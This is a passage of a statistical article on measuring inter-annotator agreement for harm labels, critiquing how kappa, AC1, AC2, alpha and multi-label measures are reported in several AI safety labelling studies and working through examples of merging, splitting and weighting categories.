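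The judge agreed with expert A on 86.8% of dialogues, with a kappa of 0.327, and with expert B on 80.0%, with a kappa of 0.387. Percent agreement therefore puts the judge closer to A, while kappa puts it closer to B. The published percentages are enough to reconstruct the counts:

| | A: harmful | A: not harmful | B: harmful | B: not harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: harmful** | 75 | 5 | 63 | 14 |
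| **Judge: not harmful** | 7 | 4 | 4 | 9 |

A called 82 of 91 dialogues harmful. A judge that called every dialogue harmful would have agreed with A 90% of the time, more often than the actual judge did, but its kappa would have been 0. B called fewer dialogues harmful, so agreeing with B depended more on telling harmful dialogues from harmless ones.

Lee and colleagues describe the alignment between judge and experts as strong, but note that the kappas are only "fair" on a widely used verbal scale. They emphasise that the judge caught between 91% and 95% of the dialogues that the experts considered harmful. This is less impressive given that it labelled 86% to 88% of all dialogues harmful. It also gave the label "harmful" to 5 of the 9 dialogues that A considered harmless and 14 of the 23 that B considered harmless. A judge that labels too many dialogues harmful would inflate the paper's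 main result, which is that attacks produced harmful counselling in 91% to 99.7% of cases, depending on the model.

The two experts agreed with each other on at most 70 of the 86 dialogues that both judged, or 81%. The paper doesn't report their agreement, but this limit follows from its other figures. Both experts called 62 of the dialogues harmful. In each of the other 24, at least one expert saw no harm. A saw no harm in at most 9 of these and B in at most 23, so they can have agreed that there was no harm in at most 8 (9 + 23 − 24). The judge agreed with A more often than B did, probably because the judge and A both called nearly everything harmful.

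*Move Fast and Mend Things*, the study of AI harms described on social media, has even less evidence about its rare label. A language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, labelled and summarised Reddit posts, and two annotators checked its output. For most tasks they marked each label or summary as correct or incorrect, and "incorrect" was rare. The last two columns below are reconstructed from the published coefficients.

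| What the annotators checked | Posts | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Errors both flagged | Errors only one flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who was affected | 14 | 85.7% | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0 | 2 |
| The author's objective | 12 | 75.0% | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0 | 3 |
| How severe the harm seemed | 8 | 87.5% | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0 | 1 |
| Who used the AI tool | 12 | 75.0% | 0.40 | 0.57 | 2 | 3 |
| Whether the summary was factual | 100 | 92.0% | 0.29 | 0.91 | 2 | 8 |
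| Whether the summary was complete | 100 | 93.0% | 0.19 | 0.92 | 1 | 7 |

The researchers attribute the low kappas to the "prevalence paradox" and prefer AC1, which stays high when one label dominates. They conclude from AC1 and percent agreement that reliability was consistently strong.

The counts don't support such a confident conclusion. In the first three rows, one annotator accepted every label, and the other flagged six errors in 34 checks. The published precision figures imply that the annotators kept two of the six flags after discussing their differences. Perhaps the first annotator was too lenient, or the second too strict, but a sample of 8 to 14 posts is too small to show whether two people would recognise the same errors. The researchers chose two posts per category to represent them all. That is a sensible way to look for problems, but it leaves very few posts for measuring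 agreement.

AC1 is also surprisingly different for two tasks that both had 75% agreement. It was 0.68 for the author's objective and 0.57 for who used the AI tool, even though the annotators found no errors in common on the first task and two on the second.

The samples of 100 summaries are larger but still contain few errors. One or both annotators flagged 10 summaries as not factual, and they agreed on only two of these. Annotators can reach an AC1 of 0.91 by reliably recognising good summaries, even if they often disagree about what counts as a bad one. After discussion, the researchers judged 93% of the summaries to be factual, an estimate that depends on how well the annotators could spot the ones that weren't.

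Kappa can also change with how researchers code the same judgements. In a separate check of whether posts described an AI harm at all, the annotators agreed on 90 of 100 posts and kappa was 0.78. These figures imply chance agreement of 0.54, which shows that the researchers calculated kappa from the labels "harm" and "no harm", which were fairly balanced. If they had coded the same verdicts as "model right" and "model wrong", the annotators would still have disagreed on 10 posts, but kappa would have been about 0.63 because the model was wrong on only 16% of posts.

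### Near misses on a five-point harm scale

When labels are degrees of harm on a scale, a researcher can also count near misses as partial agreement. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, collected 82,256 ratings of responses from eight models to 726 prompts designed to elicit harmful content. Annotators rated each response from 1 ("not at all harmful") to 5 ("extremely harmful"). For each model, the paper reports exact agreement, Krippendorff's alpha and AC2, a version of AC1 that counts near misses as partial agreement.

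The table shows four of the eight models. The last column gives the calculated AC2 that annotators would get if they rated at random with the same frequencies. The calculation assumes quadratic weights, so the penalty for a disagreement grows with the square of the number of steps between the two ratings.

| Model | Ratings of "not at all harmful" | Exact agreement | Alpha | AC2 | AC2 for random ratings |
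|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8% | 79.3% | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 | 73.4% | 61.7% | 0.28 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 89.3% | 64.5% | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Pixtral 12B | 37.6% | 45.7% | 0.69 | 0.77 | −0.10 |

Annotators' AC2 was highest for Claude Sonnet 3.5, at 0.96, and lowest for Pixtral 12B, at 0.77. Random ratings of Claude's responses would score 0.92, so 0.96 is only slightly better. Random ratings of Pixtral's responses would score just below 0, so 0.77 is strong evidence that the annotators could tell its harmful responses from its harmless ones.

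Ford and colleagues say they included AC2 to account for skewed data. They explain the high AC2 and low alpha by noting that most disagreements were between adjacent ratings. This explanation is incomplete, because alpha can also give partial credit for near misses, and they don't say which distances between ratings they used to calculate it. They also don't explain how they counted exact agreement when a dozen or more people rated each response.

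Skew alone can't explain the low alphas either. GPT-4o's ratings were more skewed than GPT-5's, but their alpha was 0.94. One likely reason for the high alpha is that 63% of GPT-4o's ratings, compared with 0.4% of GPT-5's, were for standard refusals such as "I can't help with that", which are easy to rate. GPT-5 more often engaged with the prompt, and the annotators then had to decide whether a mostly careful answer was slightly harmful.

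The distinction between "not at all" and "mildly" harmful matters for the paper's conclusions. Ford and colleagues report that the success rate of attacks on OpenAI's models rose from 19% for GPT-4o to 27% for GPT-5. These figures match the share of ratings above "not at all harmful". "Mildly harmful" ratings rose from 4.0% to 13.9%, while ratings of "moderately harmful" or worse fell from 15.2% to 12.7%. The entire increase therefore comes from the boundary between "not at all" and "mildly" harmful, where annotators disagreed most often. The group of annotators also changed, from 17 people for GPT-4o to 12 for GPT-5, so some of the increase could come from stricter annotators.

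With quadratic weights, AC2 gives 94% credit for a disagreement of one step. That is reasonable for estimating a model's average harmfulness, but too much when a single step determines whether an attack counts as successful. A coefficient calculated on the yes/no question "is this response harmful at all?" would be a better check on the attack success rate.

### Near-unanimous model judges

A low kappa in a skewed sample is sometimes less worrying if other good evidence shows that the annotators can tell the labels apart. Young and Moody (2026), in *Code as a Weapon*, had five language models judge whether each of 6,675 prompts from eight collections, most of them malicious requests, asked for working software ("code") or an explanation ("knowledge"). Average pairwise agreement was 90.4%, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.77.

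The individual collections had very different kappas. In CySecBench, which contained a mixture of both types, average agreement was 83.9% and kappa was 0.66. In RedCode, where the majority label was "code" for all 160 prompts, agreement was slightly higher, at 85.0%, but kappa was −0.08. Three other collections were also almost entirely "code", with agreement between 92.5% and 98.9% and kappas just below 0.

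Young and Moody regard these four kappas as uninformative and numerically unstable, and they consider average agreement the appropriate summary for such collections. They note that all four average agreements exceed 80%, which they describe as the conventional threshold for strong agreement. But random labels with the same frequencies would agree 86.1% of the time on RedCode, so exceeding 80% there is not evidence of strong agreement.

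Kappa for RedCode is negative because no two judges chose "knowledge" for the same prompt. All five judges chose "code" for 100 prompts, and exactly one judge chose "knowledge" for each of the other 60. If the judges had scattered their 60 "knowledge" votes at random, about eight prompts would have received two or more. None did, so observed agreement fell just below chance agreement. Perhaps none of the prompts fit the "knowledge" label.

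Young and Moody have better grounds for setting these kappas aside than the Reddit study did. The same five judges separated "code" from "knowledge" fairly well in the mixed collections, where kappa ranged from 0.66 to 0.91. An earlier panel of five different models had labelled four of the collections. On the 3,031 prompts for which both panels reached a majority decision, they matched 97.6% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.95.

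The earlier panel didn't label RedCode, and no human annotators checked the labels. The kappa of 0.91 is for the harmful_behaviors collection and leaves out 115 of its 520 prompts, because the service running one of the judges refused to process them. The other four judges split evenly on a few of these prompts, so the kappa excludes some of the hardest cases.

When one label accounts for more than 95% of a collection, Young and Moody propose reporting observed agreement "alongside or in place of" kappa. Reporting both is safer. RedCode's 85% agreement, without its kappa of −0.08, would have given readers no sign that no two judges labelled the same prompt "knowledge". Reporting the number of prompts to which two or more judges gave the rare label, which is zero for RedCode, would be even more useful.

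## What adding or merging categories does to kappa

Nobata and colleagues' trained annotators had a kappa of 0.84 when they sorted comments into clean and abusive, and 0.46 when they sorted abuse into subtypes. Kappa can also rise when the label set grows, because a longer label set lowers chance agreement as well as observed agreement. When the labels are exclusive, some short algebra shows which way kappa moves.

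### Splitting one label into two

Suppose Ana and Ben sort a new batch of 1,000 comments into "acceptable" and "objectionable". They both call 700 comments acceptable and 220 objectionable, and they disagree on the other 80, so percent agreement is 92%. Each calls 26% of the comments objectionable, so chance agreement is 0.26² + 0.74² = 0.615 and kappa is 0.79.

They then divide the objectionable comments into "hate" and "offensive", and "acceptable" becomes "neither".

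| | Ben: neither | Ben: offensive | Ben: hate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana: neither** | 700 | 35 | 5 | 740 |
| **Ana: offensive** | 35 | 120 | 30 | 185 |
| **Ana: hate** | 5 | 30 | 40 | 75 |
| **Total** | 740 | 185 | 75 | 1,000 |

Splitting a label can turn a match into a disagreement, but not the reverse. Ana and Ben still disagree on the same 80 comments, 70 of them between "offensive" and "neither" and 10 between "hate" and "neither". They now also disagree on 60 of the 220 comments that both found objectionable, so percent agreement falls from 92% to 86%. It would have stayed at 92% if they had agreed on which of those 220 comments were hateful.

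Splitting "objectionable" into "hate" and "offensive" also lowers chance agreement. "Objectionable" contributed 0.26² = 0.068 to it, while "hate" and "offensive" together contribute 0.075² + 0.185² = 0.040. The difference is 2 × 0.075 × 0.185 = 0.028, the share of comments that two people labelling at random would split between "hate" and "offensive". The lower chance agreement alone would have raised kappa from 0.79 to 0.81, but the 60 new disagreements reduced it to 0.66.

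Splitting a category can raise kappa a lot when the new categories are easy to distinguish. Suppose half of the "neither" comments are in English and half in Spanish, and a researcher replaces "neither" with "neither, English" and "neither, Spanish". Ana and Ben can both tell the languages apart, so they still agree on 86% of comments. But chance agreement drops from 0.59 to 0.31, so kappa rises from 0.66 to 0.80, even though Ana and Ben are no better at recognising hate than before.

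All this assumes that the annotators' new labels add up exactly to their old ones. This fails when a new label takes comments from several existing labels. If Ana and Ben could also choose "borderline", they might both choose it for some of the 70 comments that only one of them called offensive, and percent agreement would rise. People may also judge a comment differently when the question changes, in ways that algebra can't predict.

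### When merging two labels raises kappa

Kappa equals 1 − D/E, where D is the observed disagreement and E is the disagreement expected by chance. For Ana and Ben's three labels, D is 0.14 and E is 0.413.

Merging two labels removes the disagreements between them and leaves all the others in place. Let d be the share of comments on which one annotator chose the first label and the other chose the second, and let e be the share expected by chance. Then

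kappa after merging = 1 − (D − d) / (E − e)

This is higher than the original kappa when (D − d)/(E − e) is smaller than D/E. Multiplying both sides by E(E − e) gives DE − dE < DE − De, which simplifies to d/e > D/E. Since D/E is 1 − kappa, the rule is

merging raises kappa exactly when d / e > 1 − kappa

Merging two labels raises kappa if annotators confuse them more, relative to chance, than they confuse labels in general. Schouten published this rule in 1986, and Warrens (2010) restates it in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories* for two annotators with any label frequencies. The expected confusion e is then the proportion of items the first annotator gives one label times the proportion the second gives the other, plus the same product with the labels swapped.

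For Ana and Ben, 1 − kappa is 0.34. The table shows what each possible merger does.

| Labels merged | Observed confusion (comments) | Expected confusion (comments) | Ratio | Agreement after merging | Kappa after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and offensive | 60 | 27.8 | 2.16 | 92% | 0.79 |
| Offensive and neither | 70 | 273.8 | 0.26 | 93% | 0.50 |
| Hate and neither | 10 | 111.0 | 0.09 | 87% | 0.57 |

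Annotators confuse "offensive" and "neither" most often, so merging these two labels gives the highest percent agreement. It also gives the lowest kappa. The two labels make up 92.5% of all choices, so annotators labelling at random in the same proportions would confuse them 274 times, compared with the actual 70. After the merger, annotators only decide whether something is hate, and chance agreement is high because hate is rare.

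The same thing happens in a table Cohen published in 1960, in which the fathers and mothers of 200 children each chose one of three personality descriptions for their oldest child. Kappa was 0.49. Parents confused types 1 and 2 most often, for 12% of the children, but merging these lowers kappa to 0.31. Merging types 2 and 3, which they confused for only 8%, raises it to 0.56.

By the same rule, splitting a label in two lowers kappa when the ratio of new confusions to those expected by chance exceeds 1 minus the old kappa. Ana and Ben's kappa was 0.79 before the split into "hate" and "offensive", so the threshold is 0.21. Chance would produce 27.8 confusions between the two new labels, and 0.21 × 27.8 is about 6. To keep kappa at 0.79, Ana and Ben would have to agree on the new distinction for all but about 6 of the 220 comments that both found objectionable, or 97%. This is demanding because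 splitting a fairly uncommon label reduces chance agreement only slightly.

Ana and Ben separated "hate" from "offensive" somewhat better than they would have by guessing, despite the ratio of 2.16 for that pair. The ratio is high because the expected count of 27.8 assumes that they scatter their labels over all 1,000 comments. They mostly agree on which comments are objectionable, and they can confuse the two labels only on those comments. Among the 220 that both found objectionable, each used "hate" 70 times and "offensive" 150 times. Random choices in those proportions would produce about 95 disagreements, and they had 60, which gives a kappa of 0.37 for these comments alone.

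Merging would discard that information for a higher coefficient. Warrens warns against improving a label set by statistical criteria alone, since the merged labels may be more reliable but no longer make sense for the task. A high ratio is more useful as a sign that the guidelines should explain a distinction better.

### Kappa as a weighted average

Merging two of the three labels leaves a yes/no question about the third. The three kappas in the last column of the table above therefore measure how well Ana and Ben agree on when to use "neither" (0.79), "hate" (0.50) and "offensive" (0.57).

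The original kappa is a weighted average of these. As Warrens (2011), in *Cohen's kappa is a weighted average*, explains, the weight of each yes/no kappa is its own denominator, 1 minus its chance agreement:

kappa = (0.385 × 0.792 + 0.302 × 0.569 + 0.139 × 0.495) / (0.385 + 0.302 + 0.139) = 0.66

Kappa is a weighted average of the kappas obtained after merging labels. Earlier researchers had proved this for yes/no tables, and Warrens extended it to every way of merging labels. With five labels, for example, kappa is a weighted average of the ten kappas that result from merging one pair. Unless those ten are all equal, at least one is above the average and at least one is below it, so some merger raises kappa and another lowers it. *A family of multi-rater kappas that can always be increased and decreased* (Warrens, 2012) extends the result to kappas for more than two annotators.

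Repeated merging can change kappa substantially. Warrens uses a table of occupational status for 3,500 British fathers and sons, with five classes and a kappa of 0.18. Merging classes 4 and 5, then adding class 3 and finally class 2, raises kappa to 0.26, 0.33 and 0.41. Merging classes 1, 3 and 5 into one group and classes 2 and 4 into another instead lowers it to −0.28. Anyone who chooses the groups after seeing the data can therefore influence how reliable the labels appear.

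The exceptions are tables in which every pair of labels has the same ratio of observed to expected confusion. Perfect agreement is one case, since every ratio is 0. Warrens (2014), in *On Agreement Tables with Constant Kappa Values*, gives another, with 50 items and three labels. The observers agree on 76% of the items, and the three possible mergers raise this to 80%, 84% and 88%, but kappa stays at 0.60. The table is also a counterexample to the 2010 theorem, because it meets the theorem's only requirement, that two of the disagreement counts be different and above zero. In real data, exactly equal ratios would be rare unless the annotators agreed on everything.

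### How a rare label can hide in the total

"Hate" has only 17% of the total weight in Ana and Ben's kappa. Suppose they had recognised it no better than chance, so that each still used the label 75 times but they agreed on only 6 hateful comments instead of 40. If their matches on "offensive" and "neither" were unchanged, the kappa for "hate" against the rest would be 0.01. The overall kappa would fall only from 0.66 to 0.58, and percent agreement would be 83%. A reader who saw only these two totals would not know that agreement on "hate" was no better than chance.

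If two annotators each use a label for a share p of the items, the label's weight in kappa is 2p(1 − p), which is small for rare labels. If they used the labels in the same proportions as Davidson and colleagues' final dataset, "hate speech" would carry only about 15% of the total weight, even though the project was about detecting hate speech.

A rare label can also be much more reliable than the overall kappa suggests. An example from Warrens compares the religious affiliations of 2,574 people at age 16 and in 2004, treating the two times as two observers. The overall kappa is 0.67, but the kappa for "Jewish", the rarest category at about 2.5%, is 0.86, and the kappa for "none or other" is 0.36. "Jewish" has 4% of the weight in the overall kappa, and "none or other" has 18%.

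In *New Interpretations of Cohen's Kappa*, Warrens (2014) recommends reporting the kappa for each category along with the total. Warrens accepts the total as a rough summary because it lies between the highest and lowest category values, but notes that it can't show how agreement varies between categories when those values are very different. The values will usually be very different for harm labels, because some kinds of harm are much easier to recognise than others.

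### Merging under S and AC1

Coefficients that define chance differently don't follow the same rule. Bennett's S, which ignores label frequencies, is 0.79 for Ana and Ben's three labels and 0.84 after merging "hate" and "offensive". It is highest, at 0.86, after merging "offensive" and "neither", the merger with the lowest kappa.

*The effect of combining categories on Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S* (Warrens, 2012) proves that, unless agreement is perfect, merging some pair of categories raises S, but there may be no pair whose merger lowers it. In an invented table with three labels, 70% agreement and disagreements split equally among the three pairs of labels, S is 0.55, and merging any pair raises it to 0.60.

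S also rises if a researcher adds labels that nobody uses, which William Scott objected to in 1955. Adding seven unused labels would raise Ana and Ben's S from 0.79 to 0.84. It would also raise their AC1 from 0.82 to 0.85, because the AC1 formula contains the number of labels too. Kappa would stay at 0.66. A long list of harm types often includes some that never occur in a given sample, so S and AC1 depend on whether the researchers counted them.

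### Weighted kappa

Merging "hate" with "offensive" treats confusion between them as no disagreement at all, while ordinary kappa treats it as seriously as confusion between "hate" and "neither". Weighted kappa, which Cohen introduced in 1968, allows something in between. Each kind of disagreement gets a penalty, and

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed penalty) / (average penalty expected by chance)

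Suppose the three labels are ordered by severity, from "neither" through "offensive" to "hate". With linear weights, the penalty is the number of steps between the two labels. Ana and Ben disagree by one step on 130 comments and by two steps on 10, so the observed penalty is (130 + 2 × 10)/1,000 = 0.15 per comment. By chance, they would be one step apart on 301.6 comments and two steps apart on 111, for an expected penalty of 0.524. Linear weighted kappa is 1 − 0.15/0.524 = 0.71.

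With quadratic weights, the penalty for confusing "hate" with "neither" is four times the penalty for confusing adjacent categories. The observed penalty is then 0.17, the expected penalty is 0.746 and weighted kappa is 0.77.

Weighted kappa is higher than ordinary kappa when the annotators' disagreements are, on average, less serious than chance disagreements. Ana and Ben's disagreements average 1.07 steps, compared with 1.27 for chance disagreements. Warrens (2013), in *Weighted Kappas for 3 × 3 Tables*, shows that with three ordered labels, ordinary, linear and quadratic kappa either rise in that order, fall in that order or are all equal. They nearly always rise, and the only published exception Warrens found was Cohen's table of personality types, which have no natural order. Since quadratic kappa is usually the highest of the three, Warrens suggests judging it by a stricter standard.

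Linear weighted kappa is also an average, but only of the kappas for cut points on the scale. For Ana and Ben, these are "neither" against the other two categories (0.79) and "hate" against the other two (0.50). The average excludes the kappa for "offensive" against the rest, because a single cut point can't separate the middle of the scale from both ends.

*Cohen's linearly weighted kappa is a weighted average of 2x2 kappas* (Warrens, 2011) illustrates this with two pathologists who classified 118 slides on a five-point scale from negative to invasive cancer. Their linearly weighted kappa was 0.65. Splitting the scale in two at each of its four cut points gave kappas of 0.78, 0.66, 0.46 and 0.66. The lowest was for whether the cancer had begun to invade surrounding tissue. Researchers who use a harm scale could publish the same breakdown to show whether annotators agree on which responses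 count as harmful.

### Choosing the penalties

Whether "hate" is one step worse than "offensive" depends on the definitions. Tonneau and colleagues define hate by its target, which makes the two labels different kinds of abuse rather than different degrees of it. Under their definition, a mild joke that attacks a religious group can be "hate" while a vicious personal insult is only "offensive".

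*Kappa coefficients for dichotomous-nominal classifications* (Warrens, 2021) proposes a coefficient for label sets of this kind, with one label for "absent" and several unordered types of "present". Disagreements between two types get partial credit, and disagreements between a type and "absent" get none. If disagreements between types get no credit, the coefficient equals ordinary kappa. If they get full credit, it equals the kappa calculated after merging all the types into "present". Half credit corresponds to a penalty of 0.5 for disagreements between types and 1 for disagreements between a type and "absent", the same distances as in the earlier example for Krippendorff's alpha.

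Domenic Cicchetti proposed another scheme for scales that have an "absent" label followed by degrees of severity. It penalises confusing "absent" with the mildest degree more heavily than confusing two degrees with each other. The next table applies all these schemes to the same 1,000 comments.

| Scheme | Hate/offensive penalty | Offensive/neither penalty | Hate/neither penalty | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
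| Ordinary kappa | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.66 |
| Linear | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.71 |
| Half credit between types of abuse | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Absent, then degrees of severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Quadratic | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.77 |
| Hate and offensive merged | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.79 |

Each scheme is defensible for some purpose, so a researcher could report anything from 0.66 to 0.79 without changing a label. The penalties, like the coefficient, are best chosen before calculating anything.

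### Weighted kappa for safety labels in IndicSafe

In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) used weighted kappa to check an AI judge. They gave ten language models 6,000 prompts in 12 South Asian languages, on subjects such as caste, religion and health misinformation. The judge, GPT-4o, then labelled each of the 60,000 responses as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. Eighteen bilingual annotators labelled a 5% sample, and the judge's weighted kappa against their labels was 0.64.

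To calculate weighted kappa, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri ordered the labels as unsafe, ambiguous, refusal, safe, though they acknowledge that the labels are "not strictly ordinal". Kappa rose to 0.67. They conclude that many disagreements between the judge and the annotators came from borderline cases rather than from a systematically unreliable judge.

The rise is small, and the order of the labels makes it harder to interpret. The guidelines define "safe" to include clear and appropriate refusals, yet "refusal" is a separate label. A polite refusal to explain how to shoplift fits both. The two labels are only one step apart, so confusing them would count as a near miss, but the confusion would come from overlapping definitions and would be weak evidence of how dangerous the response was. The full table of counts would show this directly if we compared observed with expected confusion between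 "safe" and "refusal" as a ratio.

The results also differ between types of prompt:

| Type of prompt | Ordinary kappa | Linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation or conspiracy | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Gender and caste discrimination | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Harmful instructions | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Offensive or hate speech | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Harmless control prompts | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

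For misinformation, weighting raised kappa considerably, so the judge and the annotators mostly chose labels close together. For offensive or hate speech, weighting lowered kappa because their disagreements were further apart on the scale than chance disagreements would be, whereas disagreements over borderline cases should be close together. This drop may be due to sampling, since Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found clear changes only for misinformation and for deliberately ambiguous prompts. Still, the overall rise to 0.67 is weak evidence that the judge's errors on hate speech were minor.

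### Longer rating scales

*The Effect of Number of Rating Scale Categories on Levels of Interrater Reliability* (Cicchetti, Showalter and Tyrer, 1985), a simulation study, seems to suggest that more categories make ratings more reliable. Reliability rose with the number of points on the scale up to about seven, and hardly at all beyond that.

A calculation with exact agreement held fixed gives a similar pattern. Suppose two annotators use every point on a scale equally often, choose the same point for 70% of items, and differ by one point on the rest.

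| Points on the scale | Ordinary kappa | Linear weighted kappa | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

On a two-point scale, every disagreement is as large as possible. On a longer scale, a one-step disagreement is small compared with the distance between two random ratings, so weighted kappa rises quickly at first and then levels off near 1. Ordinary kappa counts near misses as full disagreements and rises only because chance agreement falls, so it can't exceed 0.70.

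Holding exact agreement at 70% isolates the effect of scale length on the coefficient, but real annotators will usually match less often when they have more points to choose from. This drop may not show up in quadratic kappa, which, as Warrens notes, can be high when exact agreement is low. If the annotators with the five-point scale matched on only 30% of items and differed by one step on the other 70%, quadratic kappa would still be 0.83.

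The simulation applies only to ordered scales. "Insult", "threat" and "misogyny" have no order, so confusing two of them isn't a near miss in the way that confusing adjacent points on a scale is. Under the splitting rule, adding another type of harm to an exclusive list can raise or lower ordinary kappa, depending on how often annotators confuse the new type with the label it came from.

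## Agreement when an item can carry several labels

The rules for splitting and merging labels apply when annotators choose exactly one label per item. When they can tick several labels, or none, two annotators' answers can partly match, and researchers have to decide how much credit to give a partial match.

### Comparing two sets of labels

Suppose Ana and Ben choose from a list of ten harm types. For one comment, Ana ticks "hate" and "threat", and Ben ticks only "hate".

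Exact match is the strictest measure, and the two annotators score 0 on it because their sets of labels differ. Hamming agreement is the share of labels on which they made the same decision. They both ticked "hate" and both left eight other labels blank, so they agree on nine labels out of ten and score 0.9. Jaccard overlap ignores the labels that both left blank. It divides the number of labels both ticked by the number that at least one of them ticked, which gives 1/2.

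*Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation* (Passonneau, 2006) introduced a fourth measure, MASI, which multiplies Jaccard overlap by a factor that depends on how the two sets relate. The factor is 1 for identical sets, 2/3 when one set contains the other, 1/3 when the sets overlap but each has a label the other lacks, and 0 when they share nothing (Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc, 2024, *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*). Ana's set contains Ben's, so their MASI score is 1/2 × 2/3 ≈ 0.33.

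| Ana ticks | Ben ticks | Exact match | Hamming | Jaccard | MASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hate, threat | hate | 0 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| hate, threat | hate, insult | 0 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| hate | threat | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| hate | nothing | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| nothing | nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 by convention | 1 by convention |

Hamming agreement is 0.9 in both the first and fourth rows. In the first, Ana and Ben agree that the comment is hateful and differ over a detail. In the fourth, one of them sees hate and the other sees no harm, which is a much more serious disagreement for anyone building a filter. Jaccard and MASI give these two rows different scores, but they give the third row 0, the same as the fourth, even though both annotators think the comment in the third row is harmful.

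In the last row, neither annotator ticks anything, so Jaccard overlap is 0/0, which researchers usually count as a full match. This convention gives credit for shared blanks, which Jaccard otherwise ignores. If Ana and Ben leave the same 90% of comments blank, their average Jaccard overlap is at least 0.90, however badly they match on the rest.

### How exact match falls as the list grows

If two annotators agree on 95% of items for each of 14 labels, and their disagreements on different labels are independent, they agree on all 14 labels for 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 49% of items. With four labels the figure would be 81%, and with 31 it would be 20%. To agree on all 14 labels for 90% of items, they would have to agree on more than 99% of items for each label.

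Disagreements are rarely independent in practice, because a confusing comment tends to cause several at once. Exact match would stay at 95% if all the disagreements fell on the same 5% of items, and would drop to 30% if no two fell on the same item. Readers therefore can't work out how often annotators agreed on each label from the exact-match figure alone. The Yahoo annotators' 60% agreement on subtypes of abuse is probably an exact-match figure.

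*Auto-Features* (Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues, 2026) reports several agreement measures for the same annotations. For each phrase in a car advert, annotators picked all the matching features from a list of about 16, or none. The material is harmless, but the task has the same structure as ticking harm types. Two people chose identical sets in only 52.5% of 118 comparisons. Cohen's kappa, calculated on the separate yes/no decisions for each feature, was 0.64. About 92% of these decisions were "no", so this kappa implies that the two people agreed on roughly 95% of them. If their disagreements had been independent across features, they would have chosen identical sets for about 42% of phrases. The observed figure was probably higher because disagreements clustered in some phrases.

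Exact match also falls as annotators choose more labels, even when the list stays the same length. Ventirozos and colleagues compared a language model's choices of features with human ones on 1,301 phrases. The two matched fully on 82% of phrases for which the human chose no features, 74% of those with one, 34% of those with two or three, and 14% of those with four or more. Annotators have more chances to differ on a comment that is hateful, threatening and profane than on a simple insult, so exact match tends to be lowest on comments with the most kinds of harm.

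Which annotator scores best can depend on whether researchers give partial credit. Cheng and colleagues compared language models with human annotators on nine labelling tasks. In a task about product descriptions, the model with the most exact matches ranked third on a weighted kappa that used MASI for its penalties. In a task about the product features mentioned in reviews, most models had almost no exact matches, so their exact-match scores barely differed.

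### How unused labels raise Hamming agreement

Hamming agreement has the opposite problem. If the list in the first example had 100 harm types instead of ten, and Ana and Ben ticked the same labels as before, their Hamming agreement would rise from 0.90 to 0.99. Exact match, Jaccard and MASI would stay the same.

In *Multi-Label Agreement*, Menzner and Leidner give the example of a drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck. Annotators may disagree about which of the two they see, but they will all agree that it isn't a horse, so adding more animals to the list makes them look more reliable. They contrast this with an aircraft engineer's checklist of possible defects. Nearly every box should stay blank, and each blank box is a useful finding because the engineer checked for that defect.

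When two annotators leave the same box blank on a list of harm types, how strongly that suggests agreement depends on how they used the list. A moderator who considers each of 30 policies in turn is doing something close to an inspection. A crowd worker who glances down 30 boxes and ticks the first that fits hasn't really made 30 decisions, so most of the blanks they share with another annotator are weak evidence of agreement.

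### Correcting set measures for chance

Krippendorff's alpha can use any of these measures, with 1 minus the similarity as the distance between two answers. Expected disagreement is then the average distance between all pairs of answers in the collection, whichever items they come from.

Menzner and Leidner publish a small example with enough data to calculate alpha in several ways. Three annotators read four sentences from news articles and ticked any of 31 types of media bias, such as "speculation" or "word choice". All three gave the first sentence the same single label, but they disagreed on the other three. The figures below aren't in the paper but are calculated from the labels it lists.

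| Measure | Average similarity, same sentence | Average similarity, any two sets | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Hamming | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| Jaccard | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| MASI | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.27 |

The uncorrected figures run from 0.25 to 0.91, but the four alphas all lie between 0.21 and 0.33. Hamming agreement starts high because most boxes are blank, and the correction removes most of that advantage because any two sets taken at random also share most of their blanks. Four sentences are far too few to judge these annotators, and the alphas won't always be this close. (The paper gives the MASI similarity as 0.509, which is too high under the usual definition, since MASI can never exceed Jaccard overlap.)

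The distance can still affect a study's conclusions. On the car adverts, kappa was 0.64 between two humans and 0.68 between a human and the language model, with overlapping confidence intervals. Alpha with MASI was 0.56 between two humans and 0.68 between a human and the model, and those intervals didn't overlap. Judged by alpha, the model agreed with humans more than they agreed with each other. Because the human comparison covered just 108 tasks and the model's covered 1,301, Ventirozos and colleagues claim only that the model is as reliable as an additional human annotator.

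### Menzner and Leidner's framework

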